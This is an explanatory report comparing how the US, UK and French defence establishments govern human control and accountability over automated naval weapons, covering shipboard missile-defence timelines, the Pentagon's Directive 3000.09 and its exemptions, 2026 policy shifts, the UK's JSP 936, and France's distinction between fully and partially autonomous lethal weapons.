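# Human control and accountability in machine-speed naval decisions: how navies compare

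## How a warship decides to fire, and how much time it has

Modern warships carry weapons that software aims and, if the crew has set it to do so, fires, because an anti-ship missile flying low over the water can travel from the horizon to the ship in less than 90 seconds, and the fastest can do it in less than 30. A machine-speed decision is one that software makes or prepares faster than a person can check each step. Navies have to settle beforehand how much of such a decision to leave to a person, and who is accountable when the ship fires at the wrong target. The time pressure is worst in missile defence, but the same problem arises with mines, torpedoes, uncrewed armed boats, and software that recommends targets to a commander.

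### One engagement, step by step

The crew tracks contacts and directs weapons from the combat information centre, a dim compartment full of screens. Ziezulewicz (2025), who interviewed American surface officers, reports in *Red Sea Attacks Are Testing Combat Information Centers Aboard U.S. Navy Warships* that 10 to 20 sailors stand watch there at any time. A tactical action officer leads them and directs the weapons when the captain is away. Their main tool is the combat management system, software that combines sensor data, ranks threats and assigns weapons. One example is the American Aegis.

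A US Navy training text, *Detect to Engage Sequence for Fire Control*, describes an imaginary engagement from the tactical action officer's point of view, aboard a cruiser 300 nautical miles off a hostile country at two in the morning. A passive receiver first picks up an aircraft's radar, matches the signal against a stored library almost at once and displays a bearing. The long-range search radar then finds a faint echo in the same direction, which gives the distance.

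Next the crew has to track the contact, following it long enough to learn its course, speed and height. *Division Officer Training*, an older lesson for junior officers, assigns this job to sailors called detector-trackers, under a supervisor responsible for the accuracy of the contact data. Software can take over the whole task. *Integrated Ship Defense* (Prengaman, Wetzlar and Bailey, 2001) describes a June 1993 trial aboard USS Whidbey Island. A computer network merged the readings of several radars, a listening set and an infrared sensor into one picture and connected it to a missile launcher and a gun. The system intercepted simulated anti-ship missiles.

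Identification is harder. An operator sends a coded radio challenge, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), and a friendly aircraft's transponder replies. An aircraft that does not reply may be neutral, hostile, or friendly with a broken transponder, according to another sheet of *Division Officer Training*. So the watch looks for other evidence, such as speed, height, route and radar emissions. A former destroyer captain told Ziezulewicz that the tactical action officer will often "hook and look", which means selecting one contact on the screen and working out what it is. Software can apply the same tests if someone has written them as rules.

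The crew must then judge what the contact is about to do. In the training scenario, the aircraft's radar stops sweeping and locks on to a single target, a sign that it will soon launch a weapon. The officer concludes that the rules of engagement, a state's orders on when its military may use force, allow him to shoot. He picks a surface-to-air missile, a computer calculates where it can meet the aircraft, and he orders "batteries release". The ship's sensors follow the target until it falls into the sea. After a miss, the crew would have to choose a weapon again, if there were still time.

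The conditions in this scenario are favourable to the officer. He faces one aircraft with no airliner near it, has minutes to think, and shoots the aircraft down before it has launched anything. He also makes every judgement himself, though software could prepare or make each of them.

### In, on and out of the loop

Three terms describe how much control a person has over a weapon's firing. With a human in the loop, the weapon fires only after a person orders that engagement. With a human on the loop, the weapon can fire by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets, and no person can intervene. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action, so the term includes weapons that a person supervises. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only targets,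 or target groups, that a person has selected.

One ship can work in more than one of these ways. According to *Mission Command at Sea and Command by Veto*, an article in the Australian Army's journal, a crew member on Australia's Hobart-class destroyers programs Aegis in advance to fire, or to recommend firing, at a threat that meets certain parameters. On one setting, the system responds as programmed unless a person monitoring it intervenes. On another, someone must take a physical action at set points before the missile can launch. People make decisions in both cases, but in the first, the crew may have made the decision that mattered hours earlier, when it chose the parameters.

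*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) separates these two sorts of influence. Direct control is what an operator can do during the event, such as overriding the machine. Indirect control is the trust that design, testing and training justify beforehand. The paper quotes an American delegation to United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, which argued that an operator "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve recommended strikes exercises little, if any, judgement. The United States had an interest in arguing this because it prefers the phrase "human judgment" to "human control", but the point is sound. The loop terms describe who has the power to act, but not what that person knows.

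The Naval Safety Center's *Shipboard Missile Firing Mishap*, a US Navy accident summary, describes operators at a missile mount who tracked and engaged three surface contacts without knowing which ships they were. A lieutenant on the telephone and a colleague on another circuit had told them to do so, and people were involved at every step.

### Command by negation

Under command by negation, which allied navies call command by veto, a subordinate or system acts unless the commander forbids it. Naval officers were used to working this way with subordinates well before they did so with software. The US joint manual on maritime operations, *JP 3-32*, treats it as the normal way for a senior officer at sea to control the commanders under him. They take the required action "without delay" and keep him informed.

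The habit developed between the Second World War and the 1950s, according to *Mission Command at Sea and Command by Veto*. Radar produced more information than a captain on the bridge could absorb, so the US Navy created the combat information centre to plot it. Aircraft and then guided weapons shortened engagements, and no captain could stay alert and informed around the clock. Captains therefore let trained warfare officers carry out a defined set of planned responses, provided the captain was present or could be reached on a communication circuit. The cruiser officer in the training scenario acts in much this way. He tells his captain of the first detection and the anti-air warfare commander of the signs of hostile intent, and then orders the shot himself.

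Command by negation has limits that matter when software takes the subordinate's place. It applies mainly to defence and routine procedure; on Australian ships the captain never gives a warfare officer the authority to launch a strike missile. The commander also remains accountable for what the delegate does, and the two need a shared tactical understanding. A warfare officer who notices something odd about a contact can hesitate or ask, while a combat management system acts only on the conditions its programmers and crew have given it. A navy that describes a human on the loop as ordinary command by negation is therefore assuming that those conditions can replace the understanding between two officers.

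### The time budget

How much time a person has depends first on the curve of the Earth. Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, and a low missile stays hidden until it rises above the horizon. If R is the Earth's radius and h the height of the radar, Pythagoras gives a distance to the horizon of roughly the square root of 2Rh. The atmosphere bends the beam slightly downwards, and engineers allow for this, as RF Cafe's *Radar Horizon / Line of Sight* explains, by pretending that the Earth's radius is a third larger than it is. With heights in metres and distance in kilometres, the multiplier comes to about 4.12. The missile has a horizon of its own, so the two distances add up:

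radar horizon in km ≈ 4.12 × (√radar height + √target height)

A radar at 16 m and a missile at 4 m give 4.12 × (4 + 2), or about 24.7 km.

Suppose that the crew needs 10 seconds to track and identify the missile, that the interceptor flies at 900 m/s, and that it must meet the missile no closer than 2 km from the ship. The time left for deciding is then:

(24.7 km − 2 km) ÷ missile speed − 10 s − (2 km ÷ interceptor speed)

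| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Flight from the horizon to 2 km from the ship | 75.7 s | 25.2 s |
| Tracking and identification | −10 s | −10 s |
| Interceptor's flight to 2 km | −2.2 s | −2.2 s |
| Left for the decision | about 63 s | about 13 s |

The first missile flies a little below the speed of sound. The second flies at well over twice the speed of sound and represents the supersonic sea-skimmers that TWZ's *Navy Blasts Supersonic Sea-Skimming Target With SM-2 Missiles In Impressive Video* describes as among the most troubling threats to US ships. A taller mast that raises the radar to 25 m adds only about 4 km of warning, which gives the ship nearly 14 more seconds against the slow missile and under 5 against the fast one.

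Prengaman and colleagues reached a similar result with rougher numbers. They put the horizon at 10 nautical miles (18.5 km) and the missile's speed at half a nautical mile a second, which leaves 20 seconds until impact. They took 15 seconds as typical for a manual decision and concluded that a human in the loop "cannot be used in this case". Their laboratory, at Johns Hopkins University, was designing the automated system that this conclusion supports, and they do not say where the 15 seconds come from. If the 15-second figure is right, a manual decision fits the budget above only against missiles slower than about 835 m/s. The case for automatic fire therefore depends on which missiles a navy expects to face.

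Officers' accounts of combat provide a partial check on these figures. In early 2024 Vice Admiral Brad Cooper told CBS's *60 Minutes* that a destroyer captain has about 9 to 15 seconds to decide whether to shoot down a ballistic missile fired from Yemen (Rev, *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks*). Commander Justin Smith of USS Mason gave the same range and said he could see such missiles one to two minutes out. These are estimates given to a television crew, and the horizon matters less for ballistic missiles because they arrive from high up. Still, they suggest that captains do make decisions of this kind in about 13 seconds. They also suggest that the 10 seconds allowed above for tracking and identification may well be too few, since even one to two minutes of warning left only seconds for the decision.

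The calculation also assumes that the radar sees the missile the moment it clears the horizon, that the missile flies straight at the ship at a steady speed, and that the interceptor reaches full speed at once. In practice, layers of moist air above the sea can let the radar detect a missile from farther away, or hide one that is within range. An aircraft or another ship may see the missile much earlier and pass on its position. The former destroyer captain told Ziezulewicz that the systems a combat information centre relies on regularly fail.

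The time budget also doesn't include a second shot. If the crew takes five seconds to confirm whether the first interceptor hit, it has to launch that interceptor much sooner to leave time for another. That leaves about 54 seconds for the first decision against the slow missile, but against the fast one the crew would have to fire more than a second before it had finished tracking and identifying the target. It must instead launch two interceptors together or rely on its close-in weapon system, an automatic gun or missile mount that works inside 2 km, such as the American Phalanx. One US destroyer in the Red Sea used its close-in gun on a cruise missile a mile away, which at 300 m/s is about five seconds from the ship.

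### What a raid changes

When several missiles arrive together, an officer has no more time to respond than for a single missile. Handling four of the fast missiles one at a time would leave the officer about three seconds for each.

The odds worsen as well. Prengaman and colleagues measure a ship's defence by the probability that it stops every missile in a raid, because a single hit may be enough to cripple it. If each shot succeeds with probability p, the ship gets M shots at each missile, and N missiles arrive, then:

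probability of stopping them all = [1 − (1 − p)^M]^N

If each shot has a 0.8 chance of stopping its missile (p = 0.8), a ship that fires once at each of four missiles stops all four about 41 per cent of the time. With three shots at each, it does so about 97 per cent of the time. The formula assumes that every shot is independent and equally good, which is not true in real engagements, but it explains why designers want several layers of weapons and want the first to fire early. The longer people deliberate, the fewer of those shots the ship has time to take.

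### Wrong and missed engagements

A ship can make two kinds of error. A wrong engagement is firing on a friendly, neutral or civilian object, and a missed engagement is failing to fire in time on a real attacker.

The American cruiser USS Gettysburg made the first kind of error in the Red Sea on 22 December 2024. It fired two missiles at two returning US Navy jets, hitting one and missing the other, as Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reported from the Navy's investigation. The watch had just changed, and The Washington Times (2025) adds that the new operators did not know the ship's IFF equipment had a fault. The jets appeared on their screens as unknown contacts.

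The second kind of error can develop from routine. Radars in the Red Sea often show streaks that look like something approaching the ship at 780 knots and then vanish. Crews learn to delete them. According to Ziezulewicz, the former destroyer captain worried that a watch that deletes clutter often enough will one day delete a missile's track. He also said the radar or the watch can swap the tracks of drones and jets on the same bearing and range, which can cause either kind of error.

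Reducing one error tends to increase the other because the evidence overlaps. A friendly jet with a dead transponder and an attacking drone can look much alike for the first few seconds. A crew or program that waits for stronger evidence will hit fewer friends but miss more attackers, and waiting uses up the time available to respond. Better evidence can ease this trade-off, though it has drawbacks. By the formula that Prengaman and colleagues use, two independent sensors that each work 95 per cent of the time will both fail only once in 400 times. But they also note that joining several systems can create duplicate or false tracks, which give an automatic weapon more things to shoot at by mistake.

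The same engineers acknowledged that using automation to react faster brings a risk of false engagements, with little or no time to intervene. They wanted designers to set a permitted rate of false actions for each stage, stricter for launching a missile than for pointing a radar at the wrong object. Such a rate reflects how many wrong engagements a navy will accept to avoid missed engagements and delay. A navy that doesn't write down a rate still accepts some risk of wrong engagements through its weapon settings and its orders to the watch.

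### Four cases

Ship self-defence, discussed so far, allows the least time and has the strongest argument for letting software fire. Three other cases need separate treatment because the person decides at a different moment in each.

With mines and torpedoes, the human decision comes well before the weapon explodes. People who lay a mine triggered by a ship's sound or magnetic field make that decision days or months ahead, and they usually cannot call it off. With a homing torpedo the gap is only minutes, and the crew can still steer some torpedoes after launch through a trailing wire.

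Armed uncrewed vessels include uncrewed surface vessels (USVs) and uncrewed underwater vehicles (UUVs). The communications link often limits human control of these vessels more than the target's speed does, because jamming can cut radio signals and seawater blocks most of them. Firlej and Taeihagh divide a weapon's autonomy into mobility, navigation, targeting and triggering. This distinction is useful because a boat that navigates by itself may still need a person to choose its target.

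When software only recommends targets, a person decides whether to fire and may have minutes or hours to check the recommendation. The danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence contradicts it. This danger grows when the software produces recommendations faster than the staff can examine them.

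## What United States policy requires

The US Navy is subject to Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued for all the armed services in November 2012 and replaced in January 2023. The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), governs how the services design, buy, test and use autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. It allows weapons that fire without a separate order for each shot, including a warship's own defences in their automatic modes. Most of its rules apply before such a weapon enters service.

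### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's central requirement is that a weapon's design must let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. It does not define "appropriate" or require that the judgement be made at the moment of firing. A captain who checks what a defensive system will shoot at and then switches it to automatic has arguably exercised judgement over every shot that follows. Whether he exercised enough would depend on how well he understood the settings and how much the traffic around the ship had changed since, but the directive contains no test for that. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty against autonomous weapons, complained that the new text kept the ambiguities of the 2012 version.

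The policy also requires a weapon to complete its engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander intends, or else break off or get further input from an operator. Its controls must make sense to a trained operator, show the state of the system, and come with clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The people who order its use or operate it must act with appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

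The glossary comes closest to a statement of risk tolerance. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not as seeking the lowest possible risk by never firing. An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets. This plainly covers a missile that veers off towards a fishing boat, but it is less clear whether it covers an airliner that a crew deliberately fires on after mistaking it for a fighter.

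The directive makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. These resemble the permitted rates of false action that Prengaman and colleagues wanted for each stage of an engagement. The directive gives no figures for these thresholds, though the Pentagon may have set them elsewhere.

### The senior review and the duty to test

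An autonomous weapon outside the exemptions needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, which means putting it into operational use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-ranking military officer, must approve it both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding.

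At the development stage, the officials must verify from the design and plans that the weapon leaves room for human judgement, will keep to the time and area its commander intends, and selects targets in a way that accounts for the risk to everything else nearby. Lawyers must have completed a preliminary review. Before fielding, tests must have assessed the weapon's reliability under realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures, and engineers must have shown that they can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Lawyers must also have completed their full review.

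A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, mission, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially. A weapon approved for the open ocean might therefore need another review before it is used in crowded coastal waters.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The earlier version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), did not allow the legal review to be waived. The 2023 waiver clause omits this exception, although another paragraph still requires the services to conduct legal reviews of the weapons they buy.

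Every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must undergo testing, even if it is exempt from senior review. This testing covers hardware and software checks and realistic trials, including a search for unexpected behaviour. After the first operational tests, any change to the system requires further checks that its critical safety features still work. The services must also watch for changes in the weapon or its surroundings that make more testing necessary.

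The directive does not require the Pentagon to publish its approvals, refusals or waivers. The procedure is public, but readers cannot learn from the directive how many naval weapons have gone through it.

### What the exemptions mean for ships

A warship's defensive weapons are usually exempt from the senior review. The exemption covers operator-supervised autonomous weapons that protect a crewed ship against time-critical or saturation attacks, provided that the weapons select and engage "materiel" targets. The directive uses "operator-supervised" to mean that a human on the loop can stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. The exemption fits the case of a sea-skimming missile that leaves the crew 13 seconds to decide, but an operator may not be able to notice, understand and stop a wrong shot in that time, even with a well-placed switch.

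The exemption also depends on purpose. A crew that wanted to use the same weapon in its automatic mode to hunt for enemy ships would need specific approval, and the regional commanders who direct American operations must ensure that nobody does so without that approval. The directive also calls for a written record of each decision that a weapon is exempt.

The word "materiel" excludes weapons that target individual people. The directive relies on the Pentagon's dictionary to define the word. A boat or an aircraft is an object even with people aboard, so the wording does not obviously rule out an automatic shot that kills them.

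In 2012 the exemption covered only weapons defending the crewed platform that carried them or a staffed fixed installation. The 2023 text added networked defence, so one ship's weapon can protect another. On its face, the text could also cover a weapon on an uncrewed vessel escorting a crewed one. It also exempted supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vessels.

The directive is looser for uncrewed vessels than for crewed ships. For uncrewed vessels, it does not require that the defence be local or that the attack be time-critical or a saturation attack, and its flow chart for deciding whether a weapon needs review shows the same difference. A supervised automatic gun on an uncrewed boat therefore seems to be exempt from review even against a slow approach that would leave a person ample time to decide. The navy accepts some risk of a wrong engagement from automatic fire aboard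 a destroyer to save the crew, but on an uncrewed vessel it takes that risk to save equipment and the mission.

The 2023 text also omits a 2012 requirement that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms be designed not to choose new targets for themselves if communications fail. The omission has a limited effect, because a weapon intended to choose its own targets when its link fails is autonomous by definition and would need the senior review unless it was exempt. But a defensive weapon on an uncrewed vessel is exempt only because it is supervised, and a lost link cuts off that supervision. The directive has no specific rule for this case. Its general rule is that a weapon must break off an engagement, or get an operator's input, when the engagement cannot stay within the commander's intentions.

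| Naval weapon or software | Is the senior review required? |
|---|---|
| Supervised automatic weapon defending a crewed ship against a time-critical or saturation attack | No |
| Supervised automatic weapon defending a deployed uncrewed vessel | No, though the 2012 text required it |
| Homing missile sent against a ship or flotilla that an operator has selected | No, because it is semi-autonomous |
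| Weapon sent to find and attack any ship of a given type | Yes, before development and before fielding |
| Mine | No, because the directive does not apply to mines |
| Software that only recommends targets | No, if it does not count as a weapon system |

The directive's definition of a target group separates the missile from a weapon that searches for a type of ship. An operator may select "a particular flotilla of enemy vessels", but a class of ship is too general to qualify. Torpedoes are harder to classify because the directive excludes munitions that an operator guides manually by wire but leaves unclear how to treat a torpedo that an operator steers part of the way before it homes by itself.

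The directive may not cover targeting software at all. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that software should count as a weapon system in its own right if it combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. At sea, that description would fit a combat management system in its automatic modes. It would fit a program that only ranks targets for an officer less well, even though the officer might trust the rankings too much (automation bias).

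### No rule that a human must be in the loop

In January 2023, Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon office responsible for the directive, told reporters that the new version "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" but sets requirements (Breaking Defense, 2023). No rule therefore requires the Navy to keep a human in the loop. An autonomous weapon can be lawful under American policy if it passes the review, or if it is exempt from review and meets the other requirements.

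Horowitz also called the revision "not a major policy change". That is fair for the rule on human judgement, whose wording is nearly the same, but the exemption for uncrewed vessels was a real change for navies.

In June 2026 a Pentagon official nevertheless described American practice in stricter terms, telling Bloomberg News that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Taken literally, the first claim does not fit a ship's gun that fires by itself while a sailor watches, which the directive expressly provides for. The official may not have counted a last-second defensive shot as a critical operational decision, or a fixed set of firing rules as AI. Either reading would make the statement consistent with the directive, but the statement would then not cover ship self-defence.

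### The push for speed in 2026

Bloomberg had asked for comment because the Pentagon had revised its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedure for choosing what to attack. Officials approved the new version in April 2026 without announcing it. It is unclassified, but the Pentagon has not released it, so the public knows about it only from Bloomberg's account, which NDTV republished as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

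A new chapter on the future of targeting describes present practice as human in the loop. It then describes future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", or a human on the loop. It adds that the speed of future war and the progress of adversaries "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The doctrine also notes "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and a need for clear ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. The chapter does not authorise any weapon, and such a system would still have to pass the senior review before it could be fielded on a ship. The chapter does show that the staff who write doctrine expect people to move from approving targets to supervising the systems that choose them, even though targeting often allows far more time than missile defence.

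Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's briefing for defence contractors, describes three January memoranda as setting a wartime-speed agenda for AI. (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.) On 5 June the President signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security that replaced one from the Biden administration. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption. CSIS reports that NSPM-11 also ordered the secretary of defense to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year so that it keeps pace with the technology.

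Five days later the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence bill that would write much of the existing directive into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would make the senior review a legal requirement and spell out part of what human judgement involves. Weapons would have to allow supervision, provide a way to intervene or stop them, have a fail-safe return to manual control, and record how they selected their targets. Those records could be very important to anyone investigating a wrong shot. The same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, so the committee was not trying to hold autonomy back.

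In July the Department of the Navy, which includes the Marine Corps, issued a data and AI strategy that treats slowness as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". Alignment means roughly how closely a system's behaviour matches what its users intend. The ranking applies to AI adoption in general, and it would be a stretch to read it as permission for more wrong engagements. It does suggest that the superiors of the Navy's programme managers would rather they accept imperfect alignment than move too slowly.

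Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth applied similar reasoning to defence against drones. In a memorandum signed on 28 September, he instructed commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a counter-drone system, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Lawyers should finish reviewing such a weapon within 10 days of receiving the information they need. The memorandum does not change the rules for using the weapons in operations.

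Two days later Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters with what he called "service-like authorities", according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*. C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) explains that the command is a response to a purchasing system that lags behind the technology. The Pentagon wants the command to reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027 and plans to send the President its choice of commander by 7 January, according to Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

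According to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the President can create the command under existing law, but the Senate must confirm its commander, and the special budget and purchasing powers that Hegseth wants may need legislation. By early December that legislation looked doubtful, judging by the title of Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

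The command's approved mission is to build and sustain low-cost uncrewed forces at scale. This does not change who must approve a shot, though it could affect who judges whether a weapon is ready. According to the National Law Review, the Senate committee's own version of the command would have authority over operational testing. The organisation that wants a weapon in service would then also help decide whether it works.

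### The overdue update of the directive

The 90 days NSPM-11 allowed for updating the directive ran out on 3 September 2026. The update was still pending in late July, when a contributor to Just Security, an online law and policy journal, argued that the directive needed tighter definitions rather than an overhaul. The contributor warned that people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised", which could lead to dangerous oversights when forces deploy the weapons.

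No revised text or news report of one had been found by 4 December, so it is unclear what, if anything, has changed. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have finished the revision without announcing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. The 2023 text is the latest public version of the policy, but it may be out of date.

A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, was partly about the same policy. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon blacklisted the company. An appeals court had upheld the blacklisting by the start of October, according to a C4ISRNET headline. Directive 3000.09 permits such weapons after review, so Anthropic's limit was stricter than the Pentagon's own.

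### Arguments for looser and tighter rules

Those who want looser rules argue mainly that a force waiting for a person at each step will act too late against an adversary that lets software choose and strike targets. The same reasoning is behind the targeting doctrine's reference to completely autonomous systems. The short time available to stop a supersonic missile supports this argument, but only for ship self-defence, where the directive already allows automatic fire without a senior review. Looser rules would matter most for attack, and there the advocates would need to show that the minutes a person spends checking lose battles. The doctrine, as Bloomberg reports it, says only that speed "may" require the change.

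Jamming gives them a better argument for uncrewed vessels. An enemy who cuts the radio link can stop a boat from attacking any target that a person has not already selected. A navy that plans to send such boats into heavily jammed waters has to let them choose targets, accept that they will sometimes be useless, or limit them to targets selected before they leave. The last option works better against a warship in port than against one moving among merchant traffic.

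AI researchers and international organisations have long argued that weapons under little human control could behave unpredictably, endanger soldiers and civilians, and escalate a war quickly, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The directive addresses the concern about unpredictability through testing, but the Pentagon's capacity for testing is shrinking. Its 2026 budget request would cut funding for the independent office for operational testing by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. The Senate draft relies on the same office to ensure that autonomous weapons work as expected against an enemy who adapts.

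The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found signs that military AI projects do not consistently follow existing guidance. For a report published on 14 October, it surveyed one official from each of 10 projects. Four answered that their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's tenets for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The Pentagon had filled only three of the 10 posts in the division that helps staff apply the tenets. The sample is small, out of more than 300 projects, and some of the 10 were at an early stage. The tenets come from a memorandum, which is less binding than a directive, and not every project was a weapon. But Directive 3000.09 also relies on the services to monitor weapons after fielding, so the officials' uncertainty about monitoring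 is a poor sign for that duty too.

Fratricide is the other main worry. People made the decisions when USS Gettysburg fired on two American jets, so keeping a human in the loop does not prevent such errors, and supporters of automation can fairly point out that software does not get confused at a change of watch. But software can repeat a mistake faster, because a wrong parameter in an automatic mode would apply to every matching aircraft until someone noticed. Comparing the two risks would require records of how often each kind of system fails or nearly fails. The Senate committee's draft would create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

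## What other governments require of their navies

Most governments with modern warships have published documents on human control over weapons, but few of these set rules that officers must follow. They range from a British directive with dozens of compulsory steps to non-binding diplomatic papers. Almost all come from a defence ministry or a government, and they cover tanks and office software as well as frigates, so readers have to work out how they apply to a ship.

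### The United Kingdom: control through settings

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), a policy statement on military AI, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People may supervise the weapon in real time or control it in advance by setting its operational parameters. The ministry warns that requiring real-time supervision in every case could needlessly restrict a weapon. For example, a ship under attack by hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound, may need defences that open fire faster than a person could react. The UK Government's Defence AI Strategy, published the same year, describes a possible future in which laser-like weapons use very fast target detection to protect ships.

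The statement is looser than the American exemption for ships because it doesn't require that an operator be able to stop the weapon. A crew could set the parameters, switch the weapon on and then have no chance to intervene in a particular shot. The ministry also says the UK has no fully autonomous weapon systems and doesn't intend to develop any. Both claims can be true only because the ministry counts setting the parameters as human involvement.

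British ministers have kept to the phrase "context-appropriate human involvement". In 2023 an MP asked the defence minister James Cartlidge to agree that weapons should always be under direct human control. He answered that there must be context-appropriate human involvement, Forces News reported. Another minister, Luke Pollard, ruled out autonomous capabilities that lack it in a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Armed Forces* (2026).

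Article 36's *New UK government position on autonomous weapons recognises that lines need to be drawn* objects that the phrase "could mean almost anything". Article 36 is a campaign group. Its co-founder, Richard Moyes, sat on the ministry's AI ethics panel, but the panel had no part in the policy on lethal autonomous weapons. The ministry argues that early limits would be arbitrary and soon out of date. Avoiding them may be a sensible way to run research, but without them nobody outside the ministry can say that a particular ship has broken the policy.

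The term "fully autonomous" has a related weakness. Enemark argued in *Written Evidence (AIW0004)* to a parliamentary committee that AI should be understood as replacing human control of one specific function. On that view, a navy could hand over tracking, identification and firing to AI one at a time and never own a weapon it would call fully autonomous.

### What JSP 936 makes compulsory

The UK Ministry of Defence later set more detailed obligations in *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936. This directive applies to the whole ministry and separates what staff must do from what they should do. Its phrase "meaningful human control" is stronger than the wording of the 2022 statement. People are to achieve this control through context-appropriate involvement.

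For each setting in which the forces will use a system, those responsible must state where a person is involved and who is ultimately accountable, and they must review this if the setting changes. If a system has several modes or levels of autonomy, they must assess how each one affects people. A new combat management system that can either recommend a shot or take it would therefore need both modes assessed.

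The level of approval depends on a rating of ethical risk, whereas the American review depends mainly on how autonomous a weapon is. A service can approve minor and moderate risks itself. Major risks need ministry-level oversight, for example by the ministry's investment committee. Severe and critical risks go to the ministry's second most senior civil servant or, exceptionally, to ministers. The rating reflects the risk that remains once safeguards are working, so if a team overrates its safeguards, senior officials might not review the weapon.

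JSP 936 also suggests how much risk the ministry might tolerate. When AI replaces a human decision, the team must consider whether the existing performance target is still acceptable. If it is, the team may aim for a system that does at least as well overall. The ministry could then accept software that makes as many wrong engagements as the crew it replaces. The directive gives no figure for wrong engagements by either the software or the crew.

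Several provisions weaken these duties. The cover note calls the directive an "aiming point" because many of the supporting tools are unfinished. It tells teams that can't yet comply to understand the risk and plan how they will comply. The directive says only that AI already in use "should" meet the requirements as far as possible. It also covers only software that counts as AI, and it distinguishes autonomous systems from automated ones, which carry out only pre-programmed actions. An older automatic gun that follows fixed rules may therefore fall outside the directive, even though it can fire without a separate order.

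The UK Ministry of Defence says that neither the operator nor the duty holder, the senior person who accepts the risk, is solely responsible for a system's behaviour. The managers above them must identify who is responsible for each contribution, including the correctness of the data engineers used to train it. A witness told a UK Parliament committee that the government's refusal to let responsibility pass to machines was an excellent starting point. But the ministry's directive accepts that nobody may be able to explain an individual decision, and relies on tests of overall performance instead. If the system fires at the wrong target, an inquiry might find out who was supposed to check the data but still not know why the software chose that target.

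The Royal Navy has nominated a senior leader to oversee its responsible use of AI, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). Leaders in this role set up governance and sign annual assurance statements, but they don't test or certify systems or direct their use in operations. The ministry describes implementation as "at a formative stage". The Submarine Delivery Agency may be the naval body furthest ahead. The ministry's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) name it among the frontrunners in applying the directive.

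Competition could make the ministry less patient with all this. Westminster Brief's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* records a Commons exchange in June 2025 in which a speaker quoted the government's defence review's warning that Britain's competitors are unlikely to follow common ethical standards. Pollard had just told the House that British forces would always comply with the law of war.

### France: fully and partially autonomous weapons

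French thinking is based on a distinction between two kinds of lethal weapon. The Comité d'éthique de la défense, which advises the defence ministry on ethics, drew this distinction for the army, air force and navy in its *Avis sur l'intégration de l'autonomie dans les systèmes d'armes létaux* (2021). It calls a fully autonomous lethal weapon a SALA, and one that has some autonomy but stays under human command a SALIA.

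A SALA is programmed to change its own operating rules, including those for engaging targets, beyond the limits people have set. It can act without a commander first assessing the situation. A SALIA may also identify, intercept and engage targets, but only after a commander has assessed the situation and assigned it the task, within a limited area and time. It must have safeguards that stop commanders from giving up their duties to assess the situation and report to their superiors.

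The committee rejects the use, manufacture and export of SALAs. They would break the chain of command, it argues, and offer no assurance of respect for the law of war. It accepts SALIAs on conditions that resemble a captain's standing orders:

- Commanders set an objective, limits of area and time, and rules of engagement for each mission.
- However urgent the situation, the chain of command must explicitly approve a new set of limits.
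- One SALIA may not give another a mission that goes beyond the original limits, a rule that would matter for a group of uncrewed boats.
- Designers include an emergency shut-off where it is appropriate.
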